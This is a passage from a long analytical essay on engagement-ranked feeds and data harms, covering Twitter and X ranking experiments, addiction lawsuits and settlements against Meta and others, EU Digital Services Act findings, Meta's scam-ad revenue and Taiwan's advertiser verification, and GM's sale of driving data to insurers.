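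Real platforms have some of the ingredients. A reply to the forum post cites Facebook's experiments with using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. But the person who asked the question doubts that changing people's tastes is worth the trouble for today's software, which can gain more by showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing people's tastes from giving them information. Someone who discovers a good cookery channel will click on its next video, but may have liked cooking all along.

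The best evidence from a live platform is a large randomised experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). The platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good, which changed what users did. The recommender learned from the new behaviour and rearranged people's feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. This confirms part of the loop, since users' behaviour changed the recommender, which then held their attention for longer. But the company's campaign started the change, not the recommender, and the recommender may only have detected interests that users already had.

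The argument's crucial step is that software learns to change people because changed people click more, and so far the evidence for this comes from simulations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Field studies depend on what platforms allow and tend to be short, while simulations depend on researchers' assumptions. A platform could test the step directly by randomly giving some users a recommender trained on long-term clicks and others one trained only on the next click. After a year, it could show both groups the same random selection of content and see whether the first group's tastes had become narrower than the second group's. Even if this test found no difference, feeds might harm people in other ways.

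### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers connect the two debates without assuming that anyone will build a superintelligence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that may not itself destroy humanity but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle. The usual example is a war between great powers.

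Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that advertising-funded recommenders could make a future catastrophe, such as a pandemic, worse. A feed that maximises time spent promotes content that makes people angry, and anger helps to polarise them. Polarised legislatures pass fewer laws, and a misinformed public is less willing to accept vaccines or quarantine. The next pandemic would then kill more people than it had to. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include a diagram of these causes but don't estimate how likely each step is. Even if each of four steps had a 50% chance, the whole chain would have only about a 6% chance. That could still matter a great deal if the pandemic were bad enough.

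Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how present harms could themselves become the catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. In her scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices, mass unemployment and violations of rights have eroded trust in institutions. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments too distrustful to cooperate drift into war.

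Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example also counts against her, because the same interconnected world developed vaccines within a year and recovered. She needs to explain why recovery would fail in her scenario, and she has to rely mostly on the loss of trust to do so.

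*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account that needs no collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to hire people and sell them things they want. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to provide schools and let people vote. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers stop earning wages, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could try to vote to protect their incomes, but rich AI companies would spend money to influence the same politicians.

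This resembles Zuboff's comparison between General Motors, which needed its workers and customers, and Google, whose users can't strike. Kulveit and colleagues extend her point from one kind of company to the whole economy. They also treat feeds as an early sign of what could happen to culture. They write that recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that more capable AI could find and exploit people's weaknesses faster.

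Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. In their scenarios, each problem makes the next one worse, and little counteracts this. But people who lose their jobs may strike, riot or elect a government that bans the machines. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they expect companies to use their wealth against such resistance. Jedlička's point still makes the outcome they describe less certain, because nobody knows which side would win.

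In these accounts, the case for restraining platforms depends on how platforms affect other risks. If feeds full of angry posts had no effect on how countries handle pandemics, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument would be much weaker, but a privacy campaigner would still object to a company that secretly tracks where people sleep.

### What the word misalignment leaves out

A critic could answer that "misalignment" makes a business decision sound like an engineering fault. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the mismatch between what platforms optimise and what people value as "functional, not intended". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes the gradual loss of control to AI as unintentional. Executives may not want users to become angrier or more predictable, but they choose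 to maximise engagement because it sells ads, and they can keep choosing it after they learn what it does to users. On this view, the algorithms are misaligned with users but aligned with the company, since they are, as Franklin (2022) puts it in slides on recommenders, "doing what they were designed to do", which is to make money for their owners.

The word also leaves out consent. Zuboff's complaint would still apply to a feed that showed everyone exactly what they would choose after careful thought, if the company had collected the data without asking. Carroll and colleagues' remedy, which is to penalise unwanted changes in taste, could make this worse. A platform would first have to train a model on people's past clicks to predict how recommendations they haven't yet seen would change their tastes. A company could use the same model to choose the recommendations that change people most.

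Work on one problem is also of limited help with the other. Finding a way to stop a future machine from resisting shutdown, for example, does nothing for someone whose location a data broker is selling today.

Some people who see feeds as an alignment problem also discuss the profit motive. In a footnote, Russell cites a comparison between uncontrollable AI and fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit at humanity's expense. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that profit-driven companies are often misaligned with society and that governments need to regulate them. The alignment view also covers a risk that a focus on ownership can miss. A public broadcaster with no advertisers or shareholders could train its feed to manipulate viewers, just as a private company could, if it judged the feed by hours watched.

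The objective therefore has to change, no matter who owns the platform. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, written for people who choose their careers and donations by how much good they expect to do, proposes better ways for users to say what they want from a feed and stronger incentives for companies to listen. Strengthening those incentives is likely to be harder. A company that earns money from every ad view has little reason to give up 30% of its engagement unless a law or the loss of its users forces it to.

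## Do engagement-ranked feeds harm their users?

Courts and regulators have begun to act against feeds built to hold attention, mostly on the ground that they harm their users. Researchers have measured some of the effects on real platforms quite well, especially those on political feeling. The effects on mental health, which most of the lawsuits are about, are harder to measure.

### How a feed scores a post

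A platform that ranks by engagement first predicts what a user will do with each post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023. The ten included retweeting a post, replying to it, watching its video and lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

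The software then has to turn these predictions into one number. It multiplies the probability of each action (*p*) by a weight (*w*), which reflects how much the company values that action, and adds up the results:

score = *p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*w*ₙ

Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a post that insults a politician and a 3% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.34. The feed ranks the insult first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

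The result depends on the weights, which people at the company choose. If a reply counted the same as a like, the photo would score higher, at 0.11 to 0.07. The insult overtakes it once a reply is worth more than three likes. People at the company may value replies because conversation sounds sociable, but the formula counts a furious reply the same as a kind one, so it can promote insults without anyone there wanting more of them.

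### What the ranking did on Twitter

Milli and colleagues tested whether this happens on a real platform. Two of them, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the simulated recommender that pushed users towards more predictable tastes. In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two lists of tweets for each person. One held the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in a random order.

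The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much values vary). If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Political tweets from the ranked list left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

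People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might only reflect a user's preference for angry accounts. Later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites, although many researchers had suspected the site of leading viewers step by step to extremist videos. Milli and colleagues' comparison largely accounts for users' own choices, because a person who follows angry accounts will see them in the chronological list too.

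When Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, which the company could take as a sign that they like it. The researchers also built a third list from the tweets participants said they valued most. It was less angry and less hostile, though it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

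The researchers had expected readers of the ranked tweets to feel happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to come back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness, so the ranking made Twitter more intense but not necessarily more unpleasant.

### Whether the anger lasts

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt just after reading a tweet. Anger at the other political party can fade within hours, so the study can't show whether the ranking changes anyone for long.

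*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 volunteers. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed contempt for political opponents or for democratic rules, then used software to move those posts up the feed for some people and down for others. People who saw more of these posts immediately felt sadder and angrier. The reranking also changed affective polarization, which is how much more people dislike the other party's supporters than their own.

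X's own ranking had no such effect in a longer experiment. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the ranking on as well as switching it off.

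Switching it on changed several things:

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

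These are large differences for seven weeks. On the Trump question, the ranking changed the view of about one person in 18, whereas the extra data behind a targeted ad adds at most about one extra buyer per 10,000 views. This comparison overstates the feed's relative effect, though, because a regular user of X might see thousands of posts in seven weeks, and each post may have had as little effect as an ad. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true effect on opinions of the investigations could be anywhere from about one to ten percentage points. The people who switched had earlier chosen to avoid the ranked feed, so they may not react as other users would.

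The worry, whichever way users move politically, is that whoever controls the ranking can shift their opinions while they think they are just catching up on the news. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations. They don't show that anyone at X intended this. They cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

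The same experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with, and these estimates were precise. This doesn't contradict Piccardi and colleagues, who changed only people's exposure to the most hostile political posts. Switching on X's ranking changes the whole mix of posts, including sport and jokes. Hostile posts can make people dislike their opponents more even if X's feed as a whole doesn't contain enough of them to have a measurable effect.

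### The dispute over the 2020 election studies

Before the X experiment, the best evidence came from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarization or political attitudes. Related studies found that people on Meta's platforms saw a lot of content from like-minded sources, but that this had no measurable effect on their attitudes. Studies of Google Search and YouTube found little evidence that their algorithms trap people in "filter bubbles", where they see only views like their own.

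Critics had two main reasons to doubt that the Meta result cleared feeds of blame. One was that the researchers needed the cooperation of Meta, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by working without X's cooperation. Like the Meta researchers, they found no effect on political attitudes when they switched the ranking off. That makes it less likely that Meta's involvement explains the earlier null result.

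The other reason is that switching off a feed doesn't undo the effects of years spent on it, so the Facebook experiment could have missed them. In the X experiment, people who tried the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. That feed then showed them posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced. Someone who had used Facebook's ranked feed for years before 2020 might similarly still have been influenced by it during the Facebook experiment.

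This explanation is plausible, but people could use it to explain away almost any unwelcome result about feeds. A platform could test it more easily on new users, by randomly giving people who join this month either a ranked or a chronological feed and comparing the two groups after a year. If ranked feeds cause the harm in the first months, the gap between the groups should appear early and remain even if the platform then gives everyone the same feed.

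### Wellbeing and compulsive use

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the ranking on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing. This counts against the claim that ranking by engagement makes the average adult miserable. It is much weaker evidence about a 13-year-old on Instagram, because the participants were X users who had signed up with a survey company. Both groups also kept using the platform, so a harm from using it at all, such as lost sleep, could have affected them equally.

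Comparing users with non-users doesn't establish the direction of cause either. Scientific American (2026) reports evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher overall wellbeing than those who don't use it at all. The apps may help them keep up with friends, but teenagers with plenty of friends also have more reason to be on Instagram. Similarly, unhappiness may lead teenagers to scroll for longer, rather than the reverse.

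To measure how a platform affects people's moods, researchers have to get a randomly chosen group to leave it. Such an experiment still misses part of the effect on teenagers. A girl who deletes Instagram alone may feel worse because her classmates still arrange everything there, while she might be happier if the whole class left. She could therefore refuse to give up the app and still wish that nobody had it, and anyone who counted only clicks and minutes would mistake her daily use for satisfaction.

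Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group of users, and the lawsuits are mainly about people in that group. Suppose that out of 100 teenagers, 95 gain one point on a wellbeing scale from using an app and five lose 15 points. The average rises by 0.2 points. The company could accurately report that its app is slightly good for teenagers on average, even though it had done great damage to five of them.

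Compulsive use means carrying on when one would rather stop, so hours spent on an app are weak evidence of it. A retired man may enjoy three hours of gardening videos a day, while a student may hate the 40 minutes she loses before every exam. If engagement-ranking software treats lingering as a sign of interest, it will keep showing people whatever they find hard to look away from. Milli and colleagues discuss the theory that software trained on quick, impulsive behaviour will learn people's impulses better than their considered wishes. Their finding about political tweets fits that theory, though it doesn't show that anyone was addicted.

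### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of American lawsuits over addictive design to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found that Meta's and YouTube's negligence was "a substantial factor" in her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July Meta and YouTube both appealed.

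The jurors heard weeks of evidence about one woman and thought the companies' carelessness had contributed substantially to her problems. In an American civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that her account is more likely true than not, and a substantial factor needn't be the only cause or the largest. The jury did not have to work out how Kaley's life would have gone without YouTube, or how many other children the apps had harmed. Answering those questions would require a comparison group, which a trial about one person doesn't have.

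The law also influenced which possible cause of harm the jury heard most about. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects companies from liability for what other people post on their sites. Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. They would have had good reason to do so even if particular videos had hurt her more. If judges overturned the verdict because of Section 230, that would not clear the platforms of harming Kaley, because the evidence about her health would be unchanged.

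The companies have since avoided a second verdict in Los Angeles. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes the next case to reach jury selection. Two girls brought it, saying they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other apps at around nine. They blamed autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user scrolls. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled with both girls. Snap then settled at the beginning of November, which ended the trial, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports. The first school district chosen for trial had also settled with all the companies.

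A settlement is poor evidence either way, because a company may pay to avoid an expensive trial that it expects to win. Settlements also make the remaining verdicts harder to interpret. If companies settle the cases they fear most and plaintiffs drop their weakest, the cases that reach a jury are not a fair sample of what happened to young people.

### New Mexico and the other states

Jurors in New Mexico's case against Meta, which covered more than addictive design, decided that the company was aware it was damaging young users' mental health and had hidden information about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps, according to Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The jury phase cost Meta $375 million. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million, including $420 million for treatment services for young people, and ordered changes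 to the apps, such as a cap on the hours that people under 17 can spend on them. Meta said it would appeal.

The first of these sums reflects the number of violations, not the damage they did. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* explains that it is based on the state's maximum fine of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. The total would have been the same whether each violation did serious harm or none. The $567 million is closer to a measure of harm, because much of it is meant to pay for care, but it also covers prevention and publicity.

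In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a far larger penalty, $25 billion, in a separate case. The penalty was for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). Meta plans to appeal that decision as well. The case has no bearing on whether feeds are addictive.

Most other states settled with Meta on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. They had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office. ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and did not admit wrongdoing. That averages at most $1.8 billion a year, or about 3% of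 Meta's roughly $60 billion profit in 2025. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge approved the deal the same day, but gives the maximum as $17.2 billion.

Meta may pay much less than that. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that Meta will owe about 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube accept matching restrictions and make matching payments. The condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to its rivals, but such switching could also limit what the deal achieves. A boy who reaches his two hours on Instagram and then opens TikTok may get no more sleep than before.

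EPIC also says that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, which showed that the company understood the risks its design posed to children. Such documents are good evidence of what executives knew but weaker evidence of how large the risk was, because a worried employee can overestimate or underestimate it, and each side's lawyers choose the documents that help them. Legal commentator Clay Calvert notes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted. The changes Meta accepted therefore reflect bargaining as well as beliefs about what hurts children.

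The changes could produce better evidence than the trial would have. Meta has six months to make them. Florida did not join the settlement, and if Meta leaves its apps unchanged there, researchers could compare teenagers in Florida with teenagers in Georgia before and after the changes. That comparison won't be possible if Meta makes the changes nationwide.

### Addictive design in European law

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can therefore act against a company that fails to deal with a risk, without proving that its app harmed a particular person.

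In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Act. It objected that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" users with new videos, which could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, took in the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

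The Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram in July. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll and could fine the company up to $12 billion. In November the Commission made a second preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about the videos themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. The Commission thinks this can damage the mental health of children and vulnerable adults.

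These findings are accusations the companies can still answer, so they carry less weight than a final decision. They are useful mainly because the Commission has separated two complaints that American lawsuits often combine. Its first complaint against TikTok would apply to any endless stream of videos, whatever their subject, while its second is about how TikTok uses each person's viewing history.

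### How much of the harm comes from personal data

By the no-profile test, some of these harms depend heavily on personal data and others hardly at all.

| Feature | Does it need personal data? | What would happen without profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No | They would still work, but with posts that suit each user less well |
| Like counts and late-night notifications | Very little | Almost nothing would change |
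| High ranking for posts that provoke replies | It helps | The platform could rank by how everyone responds |
| Rabbit holes | Yes | Recommendations would no longer follow a user's worries, though the user could still search for them |

The third row is the hardest to judge. A platform can estimate the chance of a reply from how people in general respond to a post, or from what this particular user has done before. Suppose the insulting post's score of 0.34 and the holiday photo's score of 0.20 are for an average user. A calm user might have only a 0.5% chance of replying to the insult, which lowers its score to 0.09 and puts the photo first. A user who can't resist an argument might have an 8% chance, which raises the score to 0.84 and keeps the insult first. Without profiles of individual users, the platform would show both of them the insult first.

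Removing profiles could therefore make the feed worse for people who don't like to argue. It might help the argumentative user a little, because other posts would be more likely to outrank a post scoring 0.34 than one scoring 0.84. But the simplest way to help both users would be to reduce the weight on replies, which the company could do without giving up any data.

The feed experiments can't show how much profiles matter, because a chronological feed removes both engagement ranking and the use of personal data. Separating their effects would take a third group of users who all saw the same posts, ranked by total engagement across all users. If that feed contained as much angry content as the personalised one, the engagement weights would be responsible, but if it contained much less, personal data would explain more of the anger.

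Rabbit holes depend on personal data more directly. Suppose a girl watches three videos about extreme dieting to the end. TikTok predicts that she will finish the next one too, so it gives that video a higher score, and when she watches it the prediction rises again. A feed without profiles would have no record of the first three videos. She could still search for more, or follow the people who make them, but the app would not keep showing them to her while she was trying to watch something else. Zuboff's complaint about data is closest here to the complaint about harmful feeds, because the company uses what it has learned about the girl's unhappiness to keep her watching.

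Meta's settlement with the states also treats data and design separately. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised and, separately, turn off autoplay, and their parents can make either setting the default. Most of the other changes don't involve user profiles. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta That Requires Design Changes*, they include a limit of 120 minutes a day across Instagram and Facebook, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and silent notifications during school hours. EPIC adds that Meta will hide like counts by default and prohibit filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. If the states' lawyers are right about what hurts teenagers, most of the harm would continue under a ban on behavioural advertising.

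Some of the remedies may even require more profiling. A platform has to know who is under 18 before it can limit their time, and few teenagers will volunteer their age if it means tighter limits. The states' agreement doesn't require users to show government identification. In New Mexico, the judge told Meta to improve tools including AI that estimates people's ages from who their friends are and what they post and watch. Such software has to examine adults as well as children to tell them apart.

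## Harms from using and selling the data: fraud, location tracking and pricing

People who lose savings to a fraudulent ad, or pay more for insurance because of data their car recorded, can often say how much they lost. These losses are easier to trace than the effects of social media feeds on mental health, but it can still be hard to work out how much of the loss depended on personal data.

### What Meta earned from scam ads

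In November 2025 Reuters began publishing articles based on internal Meta documents. The articles later won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods, including medical products. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the figure "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it also counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected one.

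Meta's narrower estimate, which counted only ads with clear signs of fraud, was that it showed users about 15 billion a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is roughly four a day for each daily user, with revenue of about an eighth of a cent per ad. The victims probably lost more than Meta earned, since scammers have little reason to keep buying ads that bring in less than they cost.

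Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Many of those scams involved no ads. Outside paid ads, Meta counted 22 billion scam attempts a day in places such as free listings and fake dating profiles. Mike Lavery, a former Canadian army officer, lost C$40,000 after someone hijacked a former colleague's Facebook account and used it to promote a crypto investment. The thief exploited Lavery's trust in his colleague and didn't need Facebook's data about him.

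### Why Meta kept advertisers it suspected

Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or higher. If the software accurately rated 1,000 advertisers at 90% each, Meta would ban none of them. This would protect about 100 honest businesses but let about 900 fraudulent ones keep advertising.

Under Meta's "penalty bids", a likely scammer had to bid more than other advertisers to win the same ad space. Meta would then sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The policy makes some sense for an advertiser who is probably honest, but it gives Meta a larger share of the proceeds from one who is probably running a scam.

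Meta also tolerated more violations from advertisers that spent more. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, but let some "High Value Accounts" stay on the platform with more than 500 strikes.

Meta's staff compared the cost of stricter rules with the cost of fines. They expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Checking every advertiser's identity would have cost about $2 billion to set up, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, or nearly $8 billion at 2024 revenue. In early 2025, managers told the advertiser-vetting team not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. Stone said this was not a hard limit and denied that Meta acts only when governments force it to.

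Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Reports may have fallen partly because people who get no answer tend to stop reporting. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

### Who sees the scams

Meta's ad software treats a click as a sign of interest, so someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more of them. As a result, the people most open to deception see the most scam ads. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites a 2018 Bloomberg investigation that described how the software also finds new victims. Scammers once had to guess which fake endorsement would work on which group. Facebook could work this out for them from who clicked and who bought, the same way it finds customers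 for niche products such as left-handed scissors.

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) examined ads that 132 Facebook users saw on their computers. Thirty-six of them received 80% of the views of deceptive ads, compared with 60 for ordinary ads. To find out whether Facebook or the advertisers caused such differences, the researchers looked separately at ads whose buyers had accepted the default audience of all American adults, because Facebook's software alone decided who saw those.

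Among these ads, the share that was problematic was still 7.7 percentage points higher for people born before 1980. But that category also includes clickbait and ads for gambling and loans. For deceptive ads alone, the age difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The share of deceptive ads was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants, but this result is less certain because the panel was small and the researchers made many comparisons.

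Other evidence on older users comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to Knutsson, a technology columnist, it studied the 30 biggest buyers of scam ads about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Users saw these ads 215 million times in the year to March 2026, and 73% of the views came from people over 65. Meta earned an estimated $12.4 million from the ads, or nearly six cents a view. That is about 45 times the average for scam ads worldwide, so the advertisers evidently expected to make a lot of money from each older American they reached. Meta replied that it had removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

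Without profiles, Meta's software could no longer target a person because she had clicked on a scam ad, or find others like her. Fraud would become less efficient, but a lot of it would remain, because the same advertisers could still buy space beside articles about Medicare.

### What happened in Taiwan

Taiwan tried to reduce scam ads without restricting how platforms profile their users. After a surge in investment scams, it ordered large platforms to verify the identity of all their advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. According to the Taiwanese government, investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year and impersonation scam ads fell by 94%.

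The government was judging its own policy, and it had also built an AI system to scan ads and a website where people could report them. Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it, which is a better guide to the effect of verification alone. Some of the harm Taiwan avoided also moved to other countries, where Meta showed the blocked ads more often, and one employee noted that the revenue would move with it.

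Weak enforcement therefore explains scam ads better than Zuboff's theory does. Taiwan reduced scam ads without restricting what Meta knew about its users. Google also profits from behavioural data, but it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, and Meta's staff concluded in 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Zuboff's phrase "radical indifference" fits a company that weighs fraud against fines, but a free newspaper could make the same calculation about a dishonest advertiser if it expected to get away with it.

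### Regulators and courts in 2026

Several authorities now want Meta to verify advertisers, as Taiwan required. On 3 December, the European Commission announced that scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had received billions of views in the EU, and suggested advertiser verification as one remedy (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejects the preliminary finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). In the US Senate, a bipartisan bill would require "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers, The Record reports.

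Meta has also promised more verification. PPC Land reports that it wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. The other 10% would come from what Meta calls low-risk businesses. On 2025 figures, that is nearly $20 billion, more than the $16 billion Meta once expected from scams and banned goods combined. The plan's effectiveness therefore depends on how accurately Meta judges which businesses are low-risk.

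American lawsuits have focused on Meta's role in making and selling scam ads. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first such case by a US state, filed in October. One ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. California's Santa Clara County and the Consumer Federation of America had sued earlier in the year. In one of these cases, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

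Rhode Island also alleges that Meta's AI tools helped scammers. A Reuters reporter had tested this by placing ads that offered a return of 10% a week, or more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software suggested ten new versions, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta then ran the original ads.

*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, compares two suits against Meta by people caught up in fraudulent promotions of Chinese shares. In March a federal judge in California ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the claim in one suit that its AI had written parts of the ads, but did protect it from the claim in the other that its algorithms had spread them. In June he also dismissed the suit over AI-written ads, because federal law bars suits of that kind over the purchase of shares. If other courts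 follow him, victims will find it hardest to sue over how Meta chooses who sees the scam, which is the part of the business that relies most on personal data.

### From the car to the insurer

General Motors offers drivers a service called OnStar, which can summon help after a crash and give directions. The FTC accused the company in January 2025 of using it to collect and sell data from millions of vehicles without proper consent. The data travelled in three steps:

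1. The car recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, along with its location, which for some drivers it logged every three seconds. An hour's drive at that rate produces 1,200 locations.
2. GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile credit reports.
3. Insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover.

GM had often told buyers that its Smart Driver feature would help them assess their driving, and some didn't know they had signed up. One customer complained to GM that "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company". In 2024, the New York Times reported on the driver of a leased Chevrolet, a GM make, whose premium had risen by 21%. The data company LexisNexis held a file listing his trips. Nobody has published how many GM customers paid more.

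Some drivers presumably paid less, or would have if insurers had used the data fairly. Suppose two drivers each pay $1,000 a year, and their records show that one will cost the insurer $800 on average and the other $1,200. If the insurer adjusts their premiums to match, the first driver pays $200 less and the second pays $200 more. A careful driver might reasonably want this adjustment, and some insurers offer discounts to people who agree to monitoring. But the records can be misleading. A nurse may drive late at night because of her shifts, and a driver may brake hard to avoid hitting a child.

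By the no-profile test, this harm depends entirely on personal data, because an insurer can't raise one driver's premium for hard braking without knowing who braked. It is also the clearest case so far of what Zuboff describes. Ford's chief executive had only talked about using drivers' data, but GM sold the behavioural surplus from OnStar to companies that wanted to predict how people would behave, with no advertising involved.

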